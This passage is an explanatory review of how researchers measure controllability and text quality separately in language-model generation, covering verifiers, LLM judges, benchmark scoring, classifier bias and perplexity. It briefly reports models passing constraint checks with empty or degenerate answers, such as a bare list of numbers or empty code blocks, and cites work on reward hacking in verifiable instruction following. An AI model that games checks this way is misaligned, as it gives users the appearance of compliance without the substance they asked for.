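# Measuring Controllability and Text Quality Separately in Language-Model Generation

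## Asking a model for text that meets stated conditions

Controlled text generation is the use of a language model to write text that meets conditions set in advance, such as a length, a tone, a topic or a banned word. Controllability is how reliably the model's output changes to match those conditions. Text quality is how good the text is apart from them, including how fluent, coherent, accurate and useful it is. Users want both, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other, so researchers need to measure them separately.

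### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, express the probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens as the product of these single steps:

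$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th one. Controlled generation uses the same formula, except that each step also depends on the conditions $C$, giving $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},C)$. In today's chatbots, $C$ is usually part of the user's prompt.

The procedure for generating text has no word counter. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggested this as a reason why models of the time handled length so badly. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, hit an exact word count 6% of the time but met a minimum word count 98% of the time.

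A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever it is given. Given the line "Explain the phases of the moon to a twelve-year-old", it may well write a second homework question, because lists of homework questions are common on the internet. Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant that answers. In the standard recipe, described in *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and responses, and often then on data about which of two responses people prefer. This tuning also makes the model much easier to control. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the base model Llama 2 13B averaged 41.8% accuracy at meeting the conditions, and its chat version averaged 69.6%.

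### Requests and constraints

A prompt to an assistant often has two parts, a task and the conditions that the response must satisfy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls these the request and the constraints. A rough way to tell them apart is that the request is still a complete task without the constraints, while a constraint such as "under 120 words" gives the model nothing to write about on its own.

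The common kinds of constraint are easy to recognise:

- Keyword constraints require or ban particular words.
- Length constraints set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs.
- Format constraints ask for a layout, such as a title or exactly four bullet points.
- Sentiment constraints ask for an emotional colouring, such as joy or anger.
- Topic constraints fix the subject, such as politics or sport.
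- Style constraints govern the manner. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in longer conversations, has "Write in formal tone" as an example.

Researchers often sort these conditions into hard constraints, which concern the text's words and form, and soft constraints, which concern its meaning. Length and keyword constraints are hard, while sentiment, topic and style constraints are soft. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a soft kind called method, which dictates how the model should reason, for instance by setting up a system of linear equations. A short program can usually check a hard constraint but usually not a soft one.

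The line between request and constraint is less clear than it seems from their definitions. "To a twelve-year-old" makes more sense as part of the request, since an explanation the child cannot follow fails at the task, but it could also be read as a style constraint.

### The moon-phases example

A prompt might ask a model to explain the phases of the moon to a twelve-year-old in under 120 words and without commas. The explanation is the request, and the word limit and the comma ban are the constraints. Both kinds of constraint appear in IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attach the same comma ban to requests for explanations. Four invented responses cover the possible combinations.

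| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both constraints | Response A: "The moon makes no light of its own. It shines because sunlight bounces off it. The sun always lights half of the moon but our view of that half changes as the moon circles Earth. At new moon the lit half faces away from us and the moon seems to vanish. A week later we see half of the lit side. After another week the whole lit side faces us and the moon is full. Then the bright part shrinks again. The whole cycle takes about a month." | Response B: "The moon has phases. The phases change. Each phase is different from the last phase. Sometimes the moon is big and sometimes it is small. That is how the phases of the moon work." |
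| Breaks the comma ban | Response C: "Picture a ball with a lamp shining on it: one side is bright, the other dark. The moon is like that ball, and the sun is the lamp. As the moon travels around Earth, which takes about a month, we see its bright side from different angles. When the bright side faces away from us, we call it a new moon. A week later we see half of it, a week after that we see all of it (a full moon), and then the bright part shrinks again." | Response D: "The moon changes shape because Earth's shadow covers it, sometimes a little, sometimes a lot. The moon is very big, very old, and very far away. People have walked on it, which is cool." |

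Responses A and C are 88 words each, and B and D are 34, so all four are within the word limit. Response B is grammatical and follows the instructions, but a child would learn nothing from it. Response D wrongly attributes the moon's phases to Earth's shadow, which actually causes lunar eclipses. Response C's only fault is that it contains seven commas despite the comma ban. Most teachers would hand out C rather than B, unless they had a very good reason to ban commas.

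### Verifiers and judges

A verifier is a short program that checks whether a text meets a constraint. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to write fewer than 400 words, which a word counter can check. The moon example needs two verifiers. One splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces, and the other searches for a comma. Responses A and B pass both checks, while C and D pass the first and fail the second. The checks give the same results on every run and require almost no computation. A and B get identical results because neither program evaluates the explanation.

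An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares texts according to a written prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of such judges, distinguishes two uses. A judge can answer yes or no for each constraint on a checklist, replacing a verifier for constraints that no program can check, such as "write in a formal tone". It can also assess the response as a whole. Yoon and colleagues use judges in this second way, asking for a whole number from 1 to 10 that reflects helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A competent judge with that prompt should give B a lower score for its lack of content and D a lower score for stating a false cause. But judges make mistakes, and their scores depend on which model is used.

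Overall assessment comes in two forms. In independent scoring, the judge rates each response alone, and researchers can average the scores over any set of systems. In pairwise comparison, the judge rates two responses to the same request against each other. Researchers usually shuffle which response comes first so that a bias towards one position does not decide the result. This gives only a relative verdict, but it is better suited to exposing omissions. When a judge rates response B alone, nothing in its prompt shows how much 88 comma-free words could have explained, but seeing response A as well makes the gap clear. Human raters can also use either method.

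### From several columns to one

Research on controlled generation began with models that could not take instructions. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues controlled GPT-2, a base model, by shifting its internal activations towards a chosen topic or sentiment as it wrote. A strength setting determined the size of the shift. They knew that too large a shift would ruin the text, so they measured both whether the output had the desired attribute and whether its quality deteriorated as the control grew stronger.

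In the sentiment experiments, human raters judged the sentiment of the generated text and scored its fluency from 1 to 5. Perplexity, an automatic stand-in for fluency, measures how improbable the text is according to a second language model, so lower is better. The share of distinct word pairs measures diversity and falls when a model repeats itself.

| Version of GPT-2 | Has target sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Human fluency rating |
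|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.3% | 42.1 | 0.75 | 3.54 |
| Steered | 39.6% | 41.8 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of several samples | 73.7% | 46.6 | 0.77 | 3.29 |

Steering alone doubled the success rate but lowered human ratings of fluency by three quarters of a point. Perplexity barely changed, so the loss would have gone unnoticed without the human ratings.

Later work kept this layout. *FUDGE* (2021), another method for controlling a frozen model, reported a success score, measures of quality and diversity, and human ratings of fluency. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used success, fluency and diversity as the column headings of its results table. In that table, FUDGE scores 0.78 on topic success against 0.16 for plain GPT-2, but its perplexity is 69 against 14, so the gain in control may have come with a loss of fluency.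 Liang and colleagues still define the field by both control and text quality. One of their examples, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", stays on the required topic but is ungrammatical.

Instruction tuning let users state a condition in plain words, and the models wrote fluently enough that broken grammar was no longer the obvious worry. Chen and colleagues adapted the older tasks of controlling sentiment, topic, length, keywords and toxicity to instruction prompts. They dropped the fluency score and ranked models only by accuracy, meaning the share of responses that met the condition.

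Zhou and colleagues argued that instruction following lacked a standard test. Human evaluation was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a model used as a judge might be biased or not good enough. They therefore restricted IFEval to instructions that a simple deterministic program can check. This made results from different laboratories much easier to compare, but IFEval doesn't score whether a response fulfills the rest of the request. For example, one sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words. The verifier only counts the words, so a response that names the wrong builder would still pass if it were short enough.

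Benchmarks since then have mostly added harder and more varied constraints, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes. IFBench (2025) is among the best known of those that use verifiers for scoring. Qi et al. and Baghaei Potraghloo et al. independently criticize this work for measuring whether models satisfy constraints while overlooking the effect on the answer's quality.

### Who relies on these scores

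Most users never run a benchmark and see the results as a ranking. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares AI models, assesses instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, and several developers do the same in their technical reports. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models, but it committed to running IFBench on new releases. In November 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* page still ranked models by their scores, with Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%.

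That figure is the share of prompts on which the output passed the constraint checks, but someone choosing a model for customer emails could easily read it as the share the model answers well. Response B would count fully towards it, and real models produce similar responses. Yoon and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to a prompt that called for an explanation and required exactly five numbers, and the verifier passed the response.

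Developers cite the same scores when they describe their own models. The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of openly released models, calls its 8-billion-parameter version the strongest of its class on instruction following, citing IFEval, IFBench and a third verifier-based benchmark. It omits results from Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge assesses the answers, because the judge was unavailable for those runs. Developers also use constraint benchmarks as a training signal, as *ComplexIF* (2026) notes, so that part of the training does not reward qualities the scores leave out.

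Scores on a second benchmark can change which model someone chooses. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists IFEval scores alongside scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Two small Gemma 4 models from Google score nearly the same on IFEval (86.9 and 87.8) but differ much more on AlpacaEval 2 (40.3 and 54.9).

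## How control over generated text is defined and scored

Benchmarks such as IFEval measure compliance, which is whether a model's outputs meet the conditions in their prompts. A model can comply often without being controllable, because its output can meet a condition without depending on it. For example, a model that always writes exactly 80 words would score 100% on a benchmark whose only constraint is "under 100 words", but it would still write 80 words if the user asked for under 50 or at least 200.

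To test controllability, a researcher has to keep the request fixed, change the condition and measure whether the output changes to match.

### Which outputs a user can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, make this precise with definitions from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as robots. They treat the model as a black box. A conversation starts from a prompt $x_0$, the user adds a control input $u$ (such as an instruction about length), and a readout function turns the reply into a measured value $y$ (such as its word count). For a single reply, the reachable set holds every value that some control input can produce:

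$$\mathcal{R}(x_0)=\{\,y : \text{some } u \text{ produces } y \text{ from } x_0\,\}$$

A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. The 80-word model's reachable set contains only one value.

Cheng and colleagues treat calibration as a requirement separate from reachability, meaning that the output must be a direct function of the control input. Reachability alone isn't enough because a model that picked output lengths at random would eventually produce every length, whatever the user requested.

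Nobody can try every possible instruction, so they estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the measured values into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that comes up with probability below $p$. To find all the other bins with probability at least $1-\delta$, they need this many samples:

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten length bands, $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 104 samples for each starting prompt. If a band never appears among them, the user probably can't reach it with the kind of instruction sampled. In the paper's experiments, control was fragile and varied a lot between models and tasks. Models were seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks.

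### Requested change and obtained change

A second approach starts from an existing text and compares the change a user requested with the change the model made. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. A prompt such as "make this much more formal" corresponds to a target set of four scores. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target scores and the scores of the rewritten text.

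This error has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

Suppose a user wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.2 to 0.6 and keep its formality at 0.5, but the model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4=0.25$, since the increase in difficulty was a quarter less than requested. The side-effect score is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.71$, because formality rose as much as difficulty did. A pass-or-fail check for "harder to read" would pass this rewrite.

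Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked positions at random, so it did respond to the instructions. But its median side-effect score was 0.718, about as bad as in the example, and the other Llama models had worse side-effect scores. Sampling many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target reduced the error considerably, so the models could produce better-controlled text than they usually did.

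### Comparing with no control at all

The random baseline matters because a control score means little without knowing what the model would score without the instruction. For a pass rate, the natural baseline is the pass rate on the same requests with the constraint deleted. The 80-word model passes "under 100 words" 100% of the time with or without the constraint, so the instruction contributed nothing to its pass rate.

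An easy target can make a model look controllable, as the length results from Chen and colleagues show. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 98% on minimum word counts, 76% on "at most" conditions, 58% on "between", 37% on "around" and 6% on exact counts. Accuracy was broadly higher for wider targets. A model that never saw the condition would probably show a similar pattern, so the 98% alone is weak evidence of control.

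When targets are numeric, researchers usually measure how far the output is from the target instead of counting how many outputs meet it. In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) control up to 40 attributes of a text, including word count, number of clauses and vocabulary sophistication. They take the targets from real texts, rescale each attribute to have a standard deviation of 1, and average the squared differences between target and output. OPT-350M, a small model that received no targets, had an error of 2.00. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model about 200 times larger, received the targets in its prompt and had an error of 3.11. Readers need the OPT-350M baseline to see that an error of 3.11 indicates no control rather than a modest degree of it.

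The 2.00 is the error expected from chance, since two independent draws from a distribution with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2. A system that always wrote a text with average attributes would have an error of about 1.00. This is slightly better than the 1.08 of LingGen, the trained system that Elgaar and Amiri propose, even though the constant system would be as unresponsive as the 80-word model. LingGen does respond to at least some of its targets. It missed the requested word count by 1.76 words on average, against 14.08 for the uncontrolled model. Readers can't tell this from the overall average, and studies of this kind would benefit from a constant-output baseline.

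### Pass or fail, strict or loose

The simplest score for a single constraint is a verifier's pass or fail, but a verifier can fail a response that follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks around it in the raw text make a simple string comparison fail.

IFEval has two accuracy scores. The strict score checks the response as it stands. The loose score also checks the seven versions made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and the response passes if any version does. Removing the first line prevents a response from failing because of an opening such as "Sure, here it is:". But removing a line can also bring an overlong response under its limit, so a response that broke its instruction may pass. Zhou and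 colleagues therefore use the loose score only as a complement to the strict one. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one.

### Scores per constraint and per prompt

IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of checkable instruction, and many prompts contain more than one. Results can be reported as the percentage of individual instructions a model follows or the percentage of prompts in which it follows every instruction. GPT-4's strict score was 83.6% by the first measure and 76.9% by the second.

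Yun, Peng and Shang (2025), in *ULTRABENCH*, write the two scores as follows, for $m$ prompts where prompt $i$ has $n_i$ constraints and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{per constraint}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}\qquad\quad \text{per prompt}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every $s_{ij}$ is 1, so a single failure turns it into 0. Suppose the moon-phases prompt has a third constraint, that the response must contain the word "sunlight". The four responses from the earlier example then score like this:

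| Response | Under 120 words | No commas | "Sunlight" | Share met | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good explanation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 | 1 |
| B (empty explanation) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C (good explanation) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D (false explanation) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Average constraint satisfaction across the four responses is 58% when scored per constraint and 25% when scored per prompt. Both numbers are correct, so researchers have to specify which one they report. Responses C and D get the same score.

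Benchmarks also differ in how they average. IFEval pools all constraints, while the formula above first averages within each prompt. If a model meets the only constraint in one prompt and three of nine in another, pooling gives 4/10, or 40%, and averaging by prompt gives 67%.

Some verifiers also give partial credit. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, awards about 0.96 to a 48-word response when the prompt asked for 50 words, although the response fails the strict check. The two scores can differ widely. On a constraint about unique words, models averaged 78.6% with partial credit but passed the strict check only 28.4% of the time. Partial credit is better for finding out whether a model responds to the condition at all, while the pass rate is needed for hard limits, such as the character limit on a form.

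### Classifiers and judges for soft constraints

Counting words can't show whether a story is sad, so Chen and colleagues used classifiers, which are models trained to assign a text to a category. They counted a response as correct if the classifier's label matched the requested one. If a prompt set both a sentiment and a topic, both labels had to match. Their rule for toxicity was stricter because the model wrote 20 continuations of a provocative text and succeeded only if a toxicity classifier scored all of them at 0.5 or below.

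On a sample of 200 responses per task, the classifiers agreed with human judgments 94.5% of the time for sentiment, 98.5% for topic and 89.5% for the combination. If all the disagreements on sentiment went in one direction, the measured success rate would be off by 5.5 points, more than the 3.6-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on that task.

An LLM judge with a checklist can replace the classifier, and Yun and colleagues used GPT-4.1 this way for their soft constraints. Studies of activation steering similarly use judges to score whether a chosen concept appears. Judges also make mistakes, so the problem in the next part applies to them as well as to classifiers.

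### Why counting positives gives a biased rate

Researchers usually estimate success on a soft constraint by running a classifier on every output and reporting the share it accepts, a method called classify and count. The method's bias depends on the classifier's true positive rate (tpr), the share of successful outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate (fpr), the share of failed outputs it accepts.

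Let $p$ be the true success rate. Successful outputs make up a share $p$ of the total, and the classifier accepts tpr of them. Failed outputs make up $1-p$, and it accepts fpr of them. Adding the two groups gives

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{tpr}\times p+\text{fpr}\times(1-p)$$

*Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken et al., 2026) gives the example of a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, applied to a generator that actually succeeds 30% of the time. The measured success rate is $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7=0.27+0.07=0.34$, which is four percentage points too high. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of 0.34.

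The size and direction of the error depend on $p$. For a generator that succeeds 90% of the time, the same classifier gives $0.81+0.01=0.82$, eight points too low. So the true gap of 60 points between the two generators shrinks to 48. If we knew both error rates, we could solve the equation for $p$:

$$p=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{fpr}}{\text{tpr}-\text{fpr}}$$

In the first case this gives $(0.34-0.1)/0.8=0.3$, as it should. But the error rates on a new generator's texts are unknown, and only human labels can provide them.

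### Correcting the count with human labels

Saaro and colleagues tested how much this matters. They had three older open models each write 10,000 short stories from a title and a requested sentiment (positive, neutral or negative). For each model, two computational linguists labelled 100 stories independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three classifiers labelled all the stories: a small distilled sentiment model, a prompted Llama 3.2 3B and a prompted GPT-5.

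| Generator | Success by human labels | Distilled classifier | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% |

Every classifier scored every generator lower than the humans did, mostly by rejecting stories that the humans accepted. Some researchers average over several classifiers, but that would not have removed the error here because all the classifiers shared it. The distilled classifier also ranked Llama 2 7B above the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, whereas the humans ranked the larger model higher.

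Using error rates from the 100 human labels in the equation gives a corrected rate close to the human figure for Llama 3.3, but not for Llama 2 7B. The distilled classifier accepted 60 of the 87 Llama 3.3 stories that humans accepted, and none of the others, so the corrected rate is $0.609/(60/87)\approx 88\%$. For Llama 2 7B, the same calculation gives about 92%, compared with 80% from the human labels. The error rates are themselves uncertain because they come from so few stories.

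The Bayesian correction takes this into account. It treats $p$, tpr and fpr as unknowns and gives each a probability distribution based on the human labels. If humans accept $h$ of $B$ labelled stories, and the classifier accepts $c$ of the remaining $N-B$, the model is

$$p\sim\text{Beta}(h+1,\,B-h+1),\qquad c\sim\text{Binomial}\big(N-B,\ \text{tpr}\,p+\text{fpr}(1-p)\big)$$

The Beta distribution is a curve over possible rates that narrows as labels accumulate. The classifier's true positive rate (tpr) and false positive rate (fpr) also have Beta distributions, based on how often the classifier and the humans agreed. A sampling algorithm then finds the values of $p$ that fit all the counts together.

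Saaro and colleagues checked each estimate by using the human labels alone to calculate the probability that the true rate lay below it. A probability near 0.5 means that the estimate agrees well with the labels. Across the nine pairs of generator and classifier, the probabilities were between 0 and 0.17 for the raw counts and between 0.55 and 0.80 for the corrected estimates. This test somewhat favors the correction, because the correction and the benchmark use the same human labels.

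The correction also made comparisons between generators less overconfident. Human labels gave a probability of 0.85 that Llama 3.3 70B was better than Llama 2 7B. Raw counts gave 0.00, 0.67 or 1.00 depending on the classifier, and the corrected estimates were 0.74, 0.89 and 0.97.

Automatic labels added very little information. About 9,900 labels from GPT-5 added as much as 104 more human labels at best, and the distilled classifier's labels added as little as 28 would. In a simulation with 500 human labels instead of 100, GPT-5's labels were equivalent to about 480 more human labels. Saaro and colleagues describe their tasks as toy examples, and their method assumes a single success rate for all conditions, although neutral stories seemed harder to write. But the formula applies to any imperfect classifier or judge, and a difference of a few points between two systems means little without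 some human labels to calibrate it.

### What happens as constraints multiply

Verifiers largely avoid this problem, so they are better suited to measuring how well models follow many constraints at once. Vasileva built prompts with 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types and ran them on 15 models. In a typical prompt, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs and includes several required words.

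The average pass rate for individual constraints fell slowly. With $k$ constraints in the prompt, it was close to

$$72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each extra constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its previous value. The share of prompts with every constraint met fell much faster. At eight constraints, models met 40.7% of the individual constraints but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

Responses rarely met every constraint, mainly because failures within a response were nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each constraint multiply. The exceptions were pairs of constraints that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. If eight independent constraints each had a 40.7% chance of being met, all eight would be met less than 0.1% of the time. The observed rate of 5.7% is higher at least partly because it averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard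 constraints.

| Model | Individual constraints met | Prompts with all constraints met | Constraints at which under half the prompts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer individual constraints than Llama 3.1 405B, but it met every constraint in three times as many prompts because its failures were concentrated in fewer responses. Which model looks more controllable therefore depends on whether the score counts individual constraints or fully completed prompts. Test conditions also affect the rankings. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

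She also tried to delay the collapse. Having the model plan first made no difference, while a round of self-correction or five attempts at the same prompt delayed it by one or two constraints at most.

Yun and colleagues used far more constraints, about 75 hard and 5 soft in each prompt. They derived the constraints from real web texts, edited so that at least one text met all the hard constraints. In 2025, GPT-4.1 met 80% of the hard constraints and 96% of the soft ones, but no model regularly met every hard constraint in a prompt. If the constraints were independent, a model that met each one 80% of the time would meet all 75 about once in 18 million attempts. It would need to meet each one 99.1% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. When every model scores near zero, the score per prompt can't separate good models from bad ones.

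After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on such texts, it met 75.9% of the hard constraints, up from 70.8%, but only 58.5% of the soft ones, down from 83.0%. Measuring only the hard constraints would have made this look like an improvement in control.

Contradictory constraints in the prompt can also cause a low score. Vasileva's software rejected about 98% of the 12-constraint combinations it drew. Ordinary users have no such filter, and models seldom point out the contradictions. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts with one or two contradictions, such as asking for exactly five sentences and also at least ten. GPT-4o answered 97.5% of them without mentioning the problem, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, mentioned it only 45% of the time.

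Neither of the two studies that increase the number of constraints measures text quality. Yun and colleagues describe their scores as also reflecting overall quality, but even their judge only decides whether the text meets each listed constraint. Vasileva excludes coherence, informativeness and factual accuracy because no deterministic program can check them. Her audit found that 82% of the responses that passed a constraint requiring code blocks contained empty code blocks, including all of those from GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study.

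## How text quality is defined and scored

A response full of empty code blocks passes a check for code blocks but is useless to anyone who needs the code. Capturing that failure requires a separate score for text quality. Text quality is harder to score than constraint satisfaction because it includes several properties that can vary independently.

### Language and substance

The language of a text is its grammar, its fluency (whether the sentences read naturally) and its coherence (whether they fit together). Its substance is its coverage of the subject, accuracy, depth and usefulness. A text can be strong in either one and weak in the other, as two invented explanations of the moon's phases show.

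| | Language | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Polished text: "The phases of the moon are among the loveliest sights in the night sky. People have watched them for thousands of years, and they still fascinate us today." | High | Low |
| Broken text: "Moon not make light. Sun light hit half of moon always. Moon go round Earth one month so we see more of bright half then less." | Low | High |

A rater who looked only at fluency would prefer the polished text, but a child would learn more from the broken one.

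*Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, divides quality more finely. Intrinsic quality includes accuracy, contextual quality includes completeness and relevance, and representational quality includes fluency and concision. Task-oriented quality depends on the task and, for a summary, includes faithfulness to the source. Coherence is the hardest quality to place in such a scheme. If a story's hero dies in one paragraph and is alive without explanation in the next, the fault is as much in the content as in the language, even if every sentence is well written.

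### Perplexity

To calculate perplexity, the usual stand-in for fluency, the second language model (the scorer) computes the probability of each token in the finished text given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives $p_M(S)$, the probability of the whole text $S$. With $|S|$ for the number of tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(S)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\ln p_M(S)\right)$$

Dividing by $|S|$ averages over the tokens, so a long text doesn't score badly just because it has more probabilities to multiply. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 4 means the scorer was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

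Because the scorer learned from human writing, it often gives garbled sentences a low probability, but it can also give bad text a very high one. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, damaged them by repeating their last few tokens, and scored them with GPT-2.

| Change to the passages | Average perplexity |
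|---|---|
| None | 412.0 |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 |
| Last ten tokens repeated once | 35.7 |
| Last ten tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 |

More repetitive text has lower perplexity, which counts as a better score. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, but ten extra tokens on a passage of about 87 can hardly explain a drop from 412 to 36. In a related test, removing only the final punctuation mark, a change most readers would barely notice, raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

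Average perplexity can also be misleading, so medians would be safer. Repeating a single token raised the perplexity of 70% of the passages, but the average fell by almost half because a few extreme values dominated it.

Human ratings show the same problem with probable text in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), where crowdworkers rated responses from across a wide range of probabilities. Probability was a good guide to quality over much of the range, but the most probable responses were not the best, and those at the extremes were often repetitive or nonsensical. To explain this pattern, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that good writing carries about as much information, measured by negative log-probability, as natural language does on average. Text with much more or much less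 is undesirable. Their evidence is preliminary, but if they are right, researchers should compare a system's perplexity with that of human writing instead of treating lower as better. The same objection applies to using likelihood as a training reward.

Perplexity has a further drawback for controlled generation, because the control itself can raise it. *Look It Up* (2026) tests a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that identifies machine-written text. The watermark pushes the model away from its most probable tokens, and median perplexity rose from 4.22 to 9.58. The paper reports this figure only because it is customary and calls its other quality measures more reliable. A comma ban also forces a model into less probable wording, so some of the rise in perplexity would come from the constraint rather than from worse writing.

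Perplexity doesn't measure substance, since a scorer can give a high probability to a false statement. It isn't a safe guide to a model's accuracy either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model of the standard type predicts some text accurately and confidently, there is another text that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity.

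### Correcting for rare words

Perplexity penalises rare words even in fluent sentences. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that the same tokens would have without any context:

$$\text{SLOR}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\left(\ln p_M(S)-\ln\prod_{t\in S}p(t)\right)$$

Here $p(t)$ is how common token $t$ is in general, and a higher score is better. *GenAug* (2020) gives the example of "Zimbabwe", which is rarer than "France" but just as fluent. Suppose the scorer gives "France" a probability of 1% after "She flew to", and "Zimbabwe" 0.1%. Suppose also that "France" makes up one token in 10,000 in general, and "Zimbabwe" one in 100,000. Perplexity is better with "France". But each word is 100 times more probable here than in general, so both add $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to the sum in SLOR.

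*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) compared SLOR with human fluency ratings of automatically shortened sentences. SLOR tracked the ratings better than average log-probability, which is perplexity on another scale, and slightly better than measures of word overlap with human-written versions.

The choice between perplexity and SLOR can change which system looks more fluent. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran twelve older systems on the same inputs. On sentiment control, the prompted model Falcon 40B, with no examples in its prompt, had an average perplexity of 1,911, compared with 75 for a fine-tuned system called Prior CTG (lower is better). But Falcon scored higher on SLOR, at 12.66 to 12.01. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.39 across all systems and 0.97 without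 the two prompted language models. Lorandi and Belz conclude that SLOR corrects perplexity's bias against unusual but fluent text. That is plausible, but a few extreme outputs could also have inflated Falcon's average perplexity, and only human ratings could show which ranking is right.

SLOR doesn't solve the problem of repetition. When a text keeps repeating a rare word, the word becomes almost certain in context but stays improbable in general, so each repetition gets a high score.

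### Counting repetition

Distinct-n measures repetition directly. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the score is

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, for example, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered a small model towards the concept "carrot", and it repeated the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot."

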